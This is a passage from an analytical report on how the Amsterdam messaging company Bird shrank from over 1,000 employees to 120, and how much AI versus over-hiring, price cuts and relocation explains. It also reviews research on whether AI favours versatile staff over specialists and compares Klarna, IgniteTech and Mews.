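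Most of the extra profit came from lower costs, which fell by about $47 million. The salaries of the 120 people who lost their jobs in February 2025 came to about $12 million to $16 million a year at 2025 exchange rates, or between a quarter and a third of the savings. Bird saved less than that in 2025 because it had to pay those people for the first weeks of the year and probably for a notice period. Other departures, smaller offices and cheaper software presumably account for some of the rest, as could a change in how Bird calculated the figures.

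Bird's spending had already fallen faster than it planned in 2024. Its revenue that year was 101.3% of its target and its EBITDA was 226.6%, which implies targets of about €205 million and €37 million, and costs some €44 million below plan. Bird had apparently expected its profit to fall by more than half after the price cut, from about €80 million in 2023, but it rose slightly. This makes it harder to argue that Bird made its later cuts because it was in financial trouble, although it may still have wanted to increase its profit.

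In its March letter to shareholders, Bird attributed much of the improvement to replacing 35 outside systems with its own platform, a change it had already reported in its letter for 2024. Some of the savings may only have appeared in 2025, for example if subscriptions to the old systems ran until their contracts ended. Bird also said it was using AI agents in its own operations, and that these could take actions across its platform as well as answer questions. Wilkinson does not report how much money the agents saved.

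### Earnings per employee

Dividing the $165 million in EBITDA by 120 employees gives about $1.4 million per employee. This figure is too high because the earnings are from 2025 and the headcount is from September 2026. Bird started 2025 with about 360 employees and had about 240 after the February cut. If it stayed at 240 for the rest of the year, it earned a little under $700,000 per employee. If it had already fallen to 150 soon after the cut, it earned up to $1.1 million per employee. The true figure is probably between these two.

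Even the lowest of these is a large increase from 2024, when Bird had about 360 employees and earned roughly $250,000 per employee. But earnings per employee also go up when a company cancels software subscriptions, closes an office or drops a product that made no money, even if the remaining employees get no more done. They would also go up if Bird hired an outside agency to answer customers' questions, since the agency's staff do not count as Bird's employees.

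Bird's customer numbers help explain how 120 people can run the company. When it bid for CM.com, Bird claimed about 50,000 customers, or more than 400 for each current employee. The average customer brought in less than $5,000 of net revenue in 2025, and a typical customer must have brought in far less, since Bird also serves companies as large as Meta and PayPal. Bird cannot afford an account manager for a shop that brings in a few hundred dollars a year. The shop has to sign up, connect its software and fix most problems by itself, which it could already do before generative AI.

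In the same release, Bird put its traffic at nearly 500 billion messages a year, but it now claims "trillions" on one of its web pages. It is more likely that Bird counts differently in the two places than that its traffic quadrupled in less than a year. The lower number is safer to use because Bird published it under Dutch takeover rules. It comes to about four billion messages a year per employee.

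## How much of the fall AI can account for

AI can account for at most about 40% of Bird's fall from 1,000 employees to 120, unless it was already replacing people there in 2023. The other 60% of the fall happened before March 2024, when Vis first gave AI as a reason for a job cut. The real share is probably well below 40%, because the later departures had other causes too.

### The headcount, year by year

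The most reliable figures come from the annual accounts of Bird Holding, the company's Dutch parent. *Information about Bird Holding*, a page on the Dutch business information site Liza, lists 677 employees for 2021, 688 for 2022, 434 for 2023 and 459 for 2024. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

None of these figures is close to 1,000. Dutch law requires companies to report the average for the year, which could hide only a short peak. If Bird had employed 1,000 people for half of 2022, it would have had to average about 376 in the other half to reach the yearly average of 688, but it had at least twice that many in October.

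Bird's October headcount depends on how many jobs the 31% cut removed. Computable's report on the 2022 annual results puts the cut at 240 jobs, which implies about 775 employees beforehand. But Liza does not specify whether its figures are averages. If Bird had 688 employees at the end of 2022, after the cut, it had about 997 in October, close to the peak it now claims, and cut about 310 jobs. The €8 million that Computable reports as the cost of the cut is roughly three months' pay for either 240 or 310 people, so it doesn't settle which number is right.

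The lower figure, 535, fits 2023 better. Song and Maini's profile for Contrary Research lists 487 employees in August of that year. A fall from 535 to 487 in eight months is ordinary attrition, but a fall from 688 would mean that 29% of the staff left without any announced cut. That can happen after a large round of dismissals, but somebody would probably have reported it.

Bird may also have counted freelancers and agency workers in its "more than 1,000", whom the accounts would leave out. Vis said in January 2025 that headcount had fallen by 70% in three years. With about 360 employees left, that implies about 1,200 at the start, which is consistent with that broader count. If Bird included contractors at the peak but not in the 120, the fall looks larger than it was.

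The 459 for 2024 is also hard to explain. The percentages that LayoffCheck and TechCrunch gave for the next two cuts imply that Bird had 450 employees before March 2024 and 360 afterwards. That would give an average of about 400 for the year, even if the people it dismissed stayed on the payroll until June. An initial staff of 500 fits better. The 90 dismissals in 2024 would then be 18% of the staff and the 120 in 2025 would be 29%, which people might well round to a fifth and a third. Y Combinator, an American startup programme that MessageBird joined in 2016, also lists a team of 500. Its page is undated but mentions the customer management software that Bird launched in February 2024.

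The table gives a range where the evidence allows more than one figure.

| Date | Headcount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, including SparkPost | 700 | Reported by Technical.ly |
| 2021 | 677 full-time equivalents | Reported in the accounts |
| Peak, no date given | more than 1,000 | Reported by Bird |
| October 2022 | 775 to 1,000 | Inferred from the 31% cut |
| 2022 | 688 full-time equivalents | Reported in the accounts |
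| After the 2022 cuts | 535 to 690 | Inferred |
| August 2023 | 487 | Reported by Contrary Research |
| 2023 | 434 full-time equivalents | Reported in the accounts |
| Before the March 2024 cut | 450 to 500 | Inferred |
| After the March 2024 cut | 360 to 410 | Inferred |
| 2024 | 459 full-time equivalents | Reported in the accounts |
| After the February 2025 cut | 240 to 290 | Inferred |
| Before the May 2026 cut | 150 to 290 | Inferred |
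| September 2026 | 120 | Reported by Bird |

Bird went from 1,000 employees to 120, a loss of 880 jobs. The announced cuts account for 480 to 580 of them, depending mostly on the size of the 2022 round. The other 300 to 400 or so disappeared without an announcement, including any lost before October 2022. Bird kept hiring throughout, so more people must have left than these figures suggest.

Some of those who left were senior. Vis complained that "all your executives repeatedly leave" in the LinkedIn post that accompanied his January 2025 letter, as quoted in Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's Bird is now debt free*. Any executives who quit because they thought his plan was crazy did not lose their jobs to AI, even if nobody replaced them.

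### Was it three years?

Hindustan Times reports that the fall from over 1,000 employees to 120 took three years, which cannot be right. Bird had about 430 to 490 employees in October 2023, three years before the article. To still have more than 1,000 after the 31% cut, it would have needed more than 1,450 in October 2022, about twice the figure in its accounts.

Bird lost roughly three quarters of its staff in those three years, but the fall from its peak took at least four. In September, according to Move the Needle, Bird compared the 120 only with its peak and didn't say how long the fall took. Tech.eu's headline did the same. The three-year figure may come from Vis or from a newspaper. It makes AI look more important than it was, because it places the whole fall after the release of ChatGPT, when Bird had made its largest announced cut just before the release.

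### Hiring too fast

Over-hiring and the slow integration of acquisitions, which Vis blamed in 2022, are the best-supported causes. The 2022 layoffs alone account for 27% to 35% of the 880 jobs lost.

The company also had a stronger financial reason to cut jobs than Vis admitted when he told the staff it was profitable. According to Computable, its operating loss for 2022 doubled to €63.6 million. One-off items explain much of the loss. Besides the €8 million for the dismissals, MessageBird spent €20 million on share awards for the remaining employees and wrote off the entire €24 million it had paid for 24sessions, the video meeting startup. If all three items counted towards the operating loss, it would have been about €12 million without them. Vis may have been using a measure of profit that excludes such costs.

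Bird's 2023 accounts show a profit of €17 million, although sales fell by 5%. So the company became profitable by spending less, before it had credited AI with anything.

SiliconANGLE's *Twilio lets go 17% of employees in latest workforce reduction* (2023) reported that Twilio, a larger competitor, cut 11% of its staff in September 2022 and 17% of the rest in February 2023 to lower costs. Together the two cuts come to 26%, close to MessageBird's 31%. CM.com, the Dutch competitor that Bird later tried to buy, ended 2023 with 23% fewer staff than a year earlier. All three messaging companies probably cut this deeply at about the same time because they had hired for a boom that ended. But over-hiring does not explain why Bird kept shrinking until it had 120 employees, when Twilio still had over 6,000 after its second cut.

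The write-off of 24sessions is the clearest evidence about the acquisitions. A company writes off a purchase when it no longer expects to earn the money back, so it has little reason to keep paying people to develop and sell the product. Nobody has published how many people worked on 24sessions. SparkPost matters more because it had 250 employees, but even after merging duplicate teams, the combined company needed people who knew how to run an email service.

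### Prices, locations and products

The lower prices of February 2024 are the obvious explanation for the dismissal of 90 salespeople a month later, which accounts for about 10% of the whole fall. They are a weaker explanation for the later cuts, because Bird's income appears to have grown. By Computable's figures, Bird had sales of €582 million in 2022 and paid €419 million to service providers and cloud companies, so it kept about €163 million. In 2024 it reported revenue of €207 million, probably also after such fees. That would be an increase of about a quarter, which suggests Bird could still afford the people it dismissed later.

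The move towards the United States explains which people Bird dismissed better than it explains how many, and it does not explain the timing of the May 2026 cut. In Bird (2025), a statement on its bid for CM.com, Vis wrote that Bird was strong among very large American customers and CM.com among medium-sized Benelux companies, which value local presence and personal service. He wanted to combine the two and insisted that the deal "isn't about cost-cutting". Six months later he cut jobs in Europe to be closer to the American customers, though Bird already had those customers in November. By the time of the cuts the bid had failed, so he had lost his main reason for staying in Europe.

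Bird may also have stopped doing some of the work. It used to promise to replace nearly all the software a business uses. An older company page, *Welcome to the B2B SAAS singularity*, offers a single product in place of "countless disconnected tools". Business in a Box, the version Bird launched in December 2024, covered marketing, sales, finance, human resources, IT security and engineering, according to Silicon Canals. On its newer company page, Bird says it builds communications infrastructure for AI agents.

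A company needs far fewer people to run a messaging network than to compete with Salesforce in sales software and with several other firms in payroll and accounting. The newer products also brought in little revenue. Bird's customer management software was bringing in €17 million a year by the end of 2024, about 8% of the company's total. If Bird dropped some of these products, it could have cut dozens of jobs while losing very little income.

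But the evidence for this is thin. A new slogan does not prove that a product is gone, and Bird still advertises software for "marketing to HR and sales" on its newsroom page. SparkPulse, a feed that summarises product releases, interprets Bird's releases of early 2026 as an expansion beyond messaging. Bird could settle the question by listing the products it has stopped developing.

No published evidence shows that Bird outsourced the work to people at other companies. It did the opposite with software, replacing outside systems with its own. But Bird has published no figures for freelancers or agency staff, so it could have 100 contractors in addition to its 120 employees without outsiders knowing.

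### What Bird has automated

The most specific description of AI doing work that Bird's employees might otherwise do is about programming. In January 2026 Bird released Forge Pipeline, which SparkPulse describes as "autonomous code delivery". It takes a code change that a programmer or another AI tool has written and puts it into use without further human work.

At most software companies, a second programmer reviews such a change for mistakes. In Forge Pipeline, an AI model does this review. The software then tests the change in tiers. Such pipelines usually start with quick tests that catch obvious errors, then run slower ones that check whether the whole system still works. If the change passes, the software installs it on the servers, monitors them and restores the previous version if they stop running normally.

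Only the code review clearly needs generative AI, since programmers have used automatic tests, installation and rollback for many years. Review is expensive because it takes up experienced people's time. If Bird had 100 programmers who each spent five hours a week reviewing code, and AI took over half of that work, it would save 250 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. Forge Pipeline may save more by letting each programmer finish more changes, but Bird could also use the extra capacity to build more.

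Forge Pipeline is a product for customers, and SparkPulse does not report whether Bird uses it. Bird probably does, since it moved nearly everything else onto its own software.

The same applies to Business in a Box, which included AI agents for customer support, screening job candidates and processing expenses. Of these, the customer support agents could replace the most employees, because a company with tens of thousands of customers gets the same questions over and over. Candidate screening can't have replaced many at a company that was mostly dismissing people.

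Processing expense claims also takes less work when there are fewer employees to file them. Suppose a company needs one person in human resources for every 50 employees. It needs 20 HR staff at 1,000 employees and two or three at 120, with or without AI. When a company shrinks for any reason, it also needs fewer people in finance, recruitment and IT, and people can easily credit those savings to software it introduced at the same time.

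Bird's productivity had also risen a great deal before AI was doing most of the work in any example Vis has given. Revenue after fees per full-time employee rose 91%, from about €237,000 in 2022 to €452,000 in 2024, if Bird calculated it the same way in both years. Even if AI agents had done 30% of all the work at Bird, the share Vis estimated for a process such as paying suppliers, each employee's output would have risen by only 43%. The rest of the increase must have had other causes, such as better software, more profitable customers or the end of work that earned nothing.

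### A rough estimate

When Vis first named AI as a reason for dismissals, in March 2024, Bird had 450 to 500 employees. If AI caused every departure after that, it accounts for 330 to 380 of the 880 jobs lost. The price cut better explains the loss of 90 salespeople, which leaves 240 to 290 jobs. If AI caused half of those losses, it would account for about 15% of the whole fall.

The evidence supports attributing some of the fall to AI, but not all of it. Vis named AI in both later rounds of cuts, as TechCrunch and Brussels Signal reported, and AI agents became far more capable between early 2025 and September 2026. But he put AI last of three reasons in May 2026 and has never said how many of the job cuts were due to it. An estimate of half is a guess, and anything from a tenth to a quarter seems reasonable.

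Counting departures could understate AI's effect in one respect. Bird's income grew while its staff shrank, and without AI it might have had to hire people to handle the growth. Any hiring that AI made unnecessary isn't counted in the 880 departures.

The causes also overlap. Suppose Bird closes a support team of ten in Amsterdam because its customers are in America, then opens a team of four in New York because an AI agent now answers the simple questions. The ten people in Amsterdam lost their jobs because of the move, but the new team is six people smaller because of AI. Vis could defend attributing ten, six or no job losses to AI, depending on the question.

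### What would separate the causes

Bird could narrow the estimate with data on its headcount by function and year, its number of contractors, the amount of work each function handled, and when it automated particular tasks.

To tell how much of the fall in customer support jobs was due to AI, one would need to know the size of the team, how many questions it received, how many contractors it used and when people left. Suppose Bird had 60 people in support in 2023 and 15 in 2026. AI would be the best explanation if customers asked as many questions as before, the number of contractors stayed the same and most of the 45 left in the months after an AI agent began to answer questions. If the number of questions had also fallen by three quarters, the team would have had less to do, perhaps because Bird had dropped a product or fixed the faults that people complained about. If Bird had hired 40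 agency workers in Manila, it would have outsourced the work. And if 30 of the 45 had left before the agent was ready, AI could explain at most the other 15.

Bird's full accounts for 2025, due by the end of December 2026, should show whether it lost mainly salespeople, programmers or support staff after February 2025. Dutch law requires large companies to break down their average number of employees by part of the business and to give the number who work outside the Netherlands. Liza lists only the totals, and only up to 2024. The 2025 accounts will not cover the fall to 120 in 2026, and Bird does not have to say in them when its AI tools took over any work.

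## Whether AI makes specialists less needed and versatile staff more valuable

AI lets some employees do work that used to need a specialist, mainly when they already know enough about the field to judge the result. So Vis is probably right that a company can operate with fewer specialists. His claim that versatile employees have become more valuable has weaker support. They can do more with AI, but there is little sign so far that they earn more per hour as a result.

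### The argument

In the earlier example of the late messages to Brazil, AI saves the analyst's and the writer's working time, and also the time lost in handing work from one person to another. Without it, the account manager has to explain the problem to an analyst, who gets to it on Thursday, misunderstands which messages the customer meant and pulls the data twice. Then a writer who has never spoken to the customer turns the numbers into an explanation. The three of them do perhaps four hours of work, but the customer waits a week. With an AI tool, the account manager can finish the whole job in an afternoon without handing it over to anyone.

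For this to work, the AI tool has to be nearly as good as the analyst, and the account manager has to notice when it isn't. The handovers also need to have taken a lot of time. Finally, Bird has to use the time saved to employ fewer people, because a company could instead keep everyone and answer more complaints.

Vis's two claims are also in tension. If AI supplies specialist skills to anyone who asks, the analyst can use it to write a decent apology to a customer, and versatility becomes common. Employers rarely pay extra for common skills, so versatile employees gain only if they bring something AI doesn't supply, such as enough knowledge of several fields to tell good work from bad.

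### How narrow should a job be?

Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) models the choice between narrow and broad jobs. People get better at a task when they do fewer others. But narrower jobs require more people to work together, and they misunderstand each other, wait for each other or leave the effort to someone else. A paediatrician who treated a single disease would become very good at it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Most paediatricians therefore treat nearly everything, and only diseases that take a great deal of knowledge, such as childhood cancers, have their own specialists.

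In a simplified form of the model, a team of n specialists divides its tasks equally, and each worker's output is:

y = A·n^θ − λ·n^β

The first term is what a worker produces before any loss to coordination. A is the output of someone who does every task alone, and θ determines how much people gain from narrower jobs. If θ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes each member twice as productive. The second term is the output each worker loses to coordination. λ sets the general level of that loss, and β determines how fast it rises as the team grows. β has to be larger than θ, or adding another specialist would always be worthwhile.

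A team is the best size when making it slightly larger would add as much cost as benefit. This happens when θ·A·n^(θ−1) equals λ·β·n^(β−1), where n is the number of people, so n = (θA/λβ)^(1/(β−θ)). If A is 10, θ is 0.5, and λ and β are both 1, the best team has 25 people.

AI could lower θ, since years of practice at writing data queries are worth less when a chatbot writes decent ones. If θ falls to 0.3, the best team has about 5 people, which is the kind of result Vis describes. But output per worker also falls, from 25 to 11, and no company would buy a tool that did that. (In Becker and Murphy's own derivation, A rises by about 29% when θ falls this far, because people spend less time learning and more time working. Output per worker still drops to 16.)

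A lower θ only makes specialists worse, but Vis argues that AI makes everyone else better. Raising A to 19 at the same time represents his argument more fairly. A member of a 25-person team then produces about as much as before, and someone working alone produces nearly twice as much. The best team now has about 12 people, and output per worker rises to 28. Jobs become twice as broad, which supports Vis, though the change is much smaller than a fall in team size from 25 to 5.

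AI could also make coordination easier, for example by summarising meetings or explaining an engineer's report to a salesperson. If λ halves, the best team size rises to 100 people.

| Change | Best team size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| θ falls to 0.3 | about 5 | about 11 |
| θ falls to 0.3, A rises to 19 | about 12 | about 28 |
| λ falls to 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

If θ, A and λ all change in these ways, the best team has about 32 people, slightly more than at the start. So the theory is compatible with Vis's claim and with its opposite. Bird made coordination easier when it moved its teams onto one platform, and in this model easier coordination is a reason to make jobs narrower.

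Becker and Murphy expected the growth of knowledge to favour specialists. In the full version of their equation, general knowledge multiplies the first term, so more of it has the same effect as a higher A and makes the best team larger. They point out that no more than about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years. If AI works like another large addition to general knowledge, it should continue this trend. But people had to learn the earlier knowledge before they could use it, and learning it took so long that they had to choose a field. An account manager who has a chatbot write a query doesn't have to learn how to write one. Whether AI breaks the pattern depends on how much of the learning people can skip.

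In the model, n is the size of a team, which can differ from a company's headcount. Becker and Murphy count everyone who contributes to a product as one team, even if they work for different firms, and one company can contain several teams. Suppose a company needs 5,000 units of output. With the starting values, it employs 200 people in eight teams of 25, and each person does 4% of their team's tasks. If λ halves, each person produces 50 units, so the company needs only 100 people, who form a single team and each do 1% of its tasks. Jobs have become narrower even though the company has half as many employees, so Bird's fall to 120 employees doesn't show that its jobs have become broader.

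### What happens when people use AI outside their own field

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one person with AI can match a pair of people from different functions. The researchers held one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Participants worked in research and development or in commercial jobs, and had to come up with a new product, package or way of selling for their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each function, and gave some of them a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Human experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

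The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 employees. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better and individuals with AI did 0.37 better. That second gain would put the average person with AI ahead of roughly 64% of those who worked alone without it. Pairs with AI did 0.39 better, so adding a colleague made almost no difference to average quality when people had AI.

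AI also helped people contribute outside their own specialty. Among employees working without AI, those in R&D proposed more technical ideas and those in commercial roles proposed more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among employees who used AI. Employees who seldom worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from having AI and almost nothing from having a human partner.

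This is the best evidence for Vis's claim. One person with AI did the work of two people from different functions at least as well as they did. But the participants were experienced employees working on products from their own units, so a marketer of nappies presumably already knew a fair amount about how the company makes them. They also only had to propose something, not manufacture it or find out whether customers would buy it. And people working alone wrote about 890 words on average with AI, against 380 without it, and the extra length may have impressed the raters.

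Pairs may still be better at producing excellent ideas. About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth of all proposals, compared with about 8% of those from individuals with AI. That gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a company that needs one outstanding idea should keep people in pairs, while one that needs many decent ideas can have them work alone.

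*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examined people who were further from their own field. The researchers asked employees of IG, a British financial technology company, to outline an article for its website and then write it. Some participants wrote such articles for a living, others were marketing specialists in the same department who didn't write articles, and the rest were software developers and data scientists. The researchers gave AI to a random part of each group, and IG's executives rated the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores.

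| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, everybody could produce a good outline, and the marketing specialists could also write the article about as well as the writers. The developers and data scientists could not, and AI did not raise their article scores above the 3.42 they got without it.

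*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how developers and data scientists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documentation. They took out the "marketing spin", shortened the articles so much that search engines would rank them lower, and deleted the lines inviting readers to sign up. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists improved the drafts because they knew what a good article looked like, even though they had never written one.

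The experiment had only 78 participants, about 13 for each combination of group and tool, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between the marketing specialists and the writers. The tools are also out of date now, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift as AI improves. A better model would help developers less if they kept deleting the good parts of its drafts than if they left the drafts alone.

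Vis's claim, then, is more believable for some combinations of work at Bird than for others. An account manager who reads customer emails all day can probably tell whether an AI-written apology is good. The same person would find it much harder to judge a Dutch payroll calculation or a change to the software that routes texts to a Brazilian phone operator.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether AI reduces handovers in everyday work. The INSEAD working paper *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports on a three-month experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The treatment group received an AI assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge. These employees built up more connections with colleagues and exchanged knowledge more often than those without the assistant.

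Generalists with the assistant had the largest increase in projects carried out, as Vis would predict, though specialists gained the most as sources of knowledge for their colleagues. Generalists who take on more projects seem to run into more questions they can't answer, which they then take to a specialist. But the firm kept its staff during the experiment. If it had dismissed half the specialists, people might have asked the AI assistant instead, and nobody knows how much worse the projects would have turned out.

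### Cheap skills and scarce expertise

Some economists expect nearly the reverse of what Vis describes. They think AI will make ordinary competence less valuable and deep expertise more valuable. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States between 1980 and 2018, when computers took over much of the routine work of both jobs. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their typical pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

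Autor and Thompson explain this by which tasks were left. Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping, the easy part of the job, and left the clerks with problems that required training. Fewer people could do that work, so it paid better. For inventory clerks, computers took over the hard part, such as calculating prices, and left counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can do. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they estimate that raising the expertise a job requires by one standard deviation raises its pay by 18%.

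They also apply the idea to AI. AI takes over a senior software engineer's routine coding and leaves the system design, so the engineer's pay should rise. A junior engineer's main skill is writing routine code, so junior pay should fall, even if more people enter the field. In medicine, AI that diagnoses illnesses could lower doctors' pay and let nurses do work that only doctors do now.

The nurses are the closest match to Vis's versatile employees, and Autor and Thompson think they could earn more. But nurses need a licence, which limits their number, while querying Bird's database requires none. If AI takes over the difficult part of data analysis, every account manager at Bird can do the rest, and so can every applicant for the job, which should hold down pay for the skill. If AI takes over only the easy queries, Bird needs fewer analysts but depends heavily on those who can work out why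 two Brazilian operators report different delivery times.

This framework doesn't fully fit Bird, because Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks computers don't take over stay together in the same job, whereas Vis is talking about regrouping them. Recent theoretical work by Garicano, Li and Wu allows for regrouping. As *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, AI can take an easily separated task out of a job and leave the person with a narrower one, but a job whose tasks depend closely on each other stays whole. Writing a standard invoice is easy to separate, but advising a customer whose messages are late isn't, because the person who looks at the data needs to know what the customer is worried about. Vis's versatile account manager makes more sense for this second kind of work.

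The data on clerks also come from a time when computers mostly followed explicit rules, whereas AI can learn skills that nobody knows how to write down. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a simpler explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks, which seems to fit Bird as well: employers needed fewer of them once each could do more.

### Who checks the work

The account manager with the Brazilian complaint could ask an AI tool how many messages arrived late and get a tidy table with the wrong answer. A mobile operator can accept a message well before it reaches the phone. If the tool counts accepted messages as delivered, the table leaves out most of the delay. An experienced analyst would probably spot this quickly, but an account manager might miss it and tell the customer that nothing is wrong.

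The Procter & Gamble experiment gives some reason to worry about this even among people who know their field. Participants wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, and participants with AI about 37%, compared with 20% for picking at random. Participants with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better on average. But they were worse at judging which of their ideas was best, and in Vis's argument that judgement is most of what the human is there for.

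A company doesn't need a full team of specialists to check AI's work, though. Suppose ten analysts used to handle 200 requests a week, and account managers now handle all of them with AI. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each result, checking takes 50 hours a week, so the company needs one or two analysts instead of ten. Vis would be right that the company needs fewer specialists, but it could hardly do without the last one, and it should probably keep its best. By this logic, a company should keep an outstanding analyst even if they can't do anything else, yet Bird reportedly let high performers go because they lacked skills in other fields.

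Some work needs less checking by experts. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and an employee can see whether a web page looks right, but mistakes in a contract or a tax return may not show up for years. A company can also have one AI model check another, as Bird's Forge Pipeline does with code. This catches many errors, but both models can miss the same one, particularly when the mistake is in the request rather than in how the model carried it out.

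Bird can also buy expertise from outside, for example by paying a law firm for a few hours of advice on Brazilian telecoms law each year. It then needs the specialist as much as before but doesn't have to employ one.

The strongest reply to the worry about checking is that AI may soon need much less of it. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess, where people working with computers could beat computers playing alone until the programs improved so much that the human added nothing. They suspect the same may be happening in customer service. This would be bad for specialists, but it wouldn't help versatile employees either. If the AI tool handles the Brazilian complaint correctly from start to finish, Bird doesn't need an account manager who can judge three kinds of work.

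A company that relies on a few experts also has to hire or train them. Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI transformation at IG, told Harvard Business Review that companies which hire only experts to edit AI's work "destroy the pipeline for cultivating future experts". Autor and Thompson are more optimistic, and expect apprenticeships, residencies like those in medicine, and simulators to replace the experience that junior jobs used to provide, if experts are valuable enough to justify the cost. Bird is small enough to hire people trained by other companies, but Autor and Thompson note that not every company can do that at once.

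New specialisms will also appear. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that did not exist before 1970, and such jobs pay more because few people have the expertise for them. Bird, for example, now needs someone who knows how AI agents misuse a mailbox, which was not a specialism five years ago.

### What employers ask for and what they pay

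If Vis is right, employers should be asking for broader combinations of skills and paying more for them. The most direct evidence comes from Chin and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They compared job posts that involve AI with posts that don't. A post might involve AI because the client wants someone to build a chatbot or correct AI output, for example.

Clients asked for slightly more tasks in the posts involving AI, an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19 in the others. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI were also more common, making up 8.4% of the pairs in the AI posts and 2.4% in the others. Most of the tasks in these unusual pairs were familiar, so clients were mainly combining old skills in new ways.

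Hourly rates for this work were only about 1.5% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Budgets for fixed-price projects were 52% higher, but the projects were probably larger, since freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work put in 41% more hours over the first 90 days. So people who can combine unusual tasks seem to get more work, but not noticeably higher hourly pay. The extra hours also don't fit well with the idea that AI lets clients get by with less labour, although a more ambitious project may still need fewer people than it would have without AI.

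This evidence is limited because clients who want a chatbot are often hiring a chatbot specialist, even if the post lists four tasks. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused clients to recombine traditional tasks. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit if businesses believe that AI creates work for freelancers.

The same data suggest that AI's effect on specialists depends on their field. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writers fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, while video and animation gained share. People use ChatGPT heavily for writing but rarely for video. In 43 of 63 categories of work, heavy ChatGPT use went with a falling share of posts, and light use with a rising share. The other 20 showed the opposite, so ChatGPT can't be the only reason for the changes.

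People are trying to work outside their own fields. Among work messages to ChatGPT that OpenAI could match to the tasks of a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. An account manager writing a data query would be an example. The figure doesn't show how much of this work was right, or whether a specialist would otherwise have done it. Much of it may be work that nobody would have bothered to do.

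Outside freelancing, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and estimate which ones generative AI could substantially speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the share of such tasks fell. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from both changes happening together.

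So employers do rewrite jobs, as Vis's argument requires. But they seem to be removing tasks that AI can help with, whereas his versatile account manager would take on more of them, such as data analysis and drafting. Perhaps employers no longer list work that they expect AI to do. Wang and colleagues measured how exposed the tasks were to AI, not how many functions they came from, so their results can't show whether jobs have become broader.

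Bird still wants to hire engineers, salespeople and marketers in the United States. Those are specialist job titles, but a marketer at such a small company may well do the work of several departments, so the hiring plans don't settle the question either.

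## Other companies that cited AI, and the wider job market

Bird shrank more than other well-known companies that attribute staffing changes to AI, and those companies made their changes differently. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, mostly stopped hiring. IgniteTech, an American software company, replaced most of its employees with new ones. Mews, an Amsterdam company that sells software to hotels, dismissed 15% of its staff in a single round.

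| Company | Size | How | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | more than 1,000 to 120 | Dismissals and unannounced departures over at least four years | Over-hiring, then location and AI | Higher profit, $450 million loan |
| Klarna | 6,075 to 2,588 full-time equivalents, 2022 to 2026 | Layoffs in 2022, then mostly attrition | AI | Higher revenue, renewed hiring for customer service |
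| IgniteTech | nearly 80% of staff, 2023 to early 2024 | Dismissals, with new people hired | Employees resisted AI | New AI products, an acquisition |
| Mews | about 170 jobs, July 2026 | One round of dismissals | AI, partly in anticipation | Too early to tell |

### Klarna

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. The staff figures in the table are averages for the first half of each year, from Klarna's *Interim report* (2026). Average staff numbers fell by 57%, while net operating income doubled from SEK 7.5 billion to SEK 15.2 billion.

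About a quarter of the fall had happened by the first half of 2023, too early for generative AI to have caused much of it. Klarna announced in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, that it would cut about 10% of its staff. Its valuation also dropped from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in a funding round, and heise online's *After AI offensive* suggests that this drop led to chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski's later enthusiasm for AI. Klarna's cuts therefore began much as Bird's did, after a boom.

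Klarna froze most hiring outside engineering from 2023, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Siemiatkowski says about 20% of staff leave each year, which matches the company's accounts, where the average number of staff fell by 24%, 18% and 20% in the next three years. HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* quotes him as saying that Klarna can avoid layoffs because it isn't recruiting. That may well be true of recent years, but the headline leaves out the layoffs in 2022.

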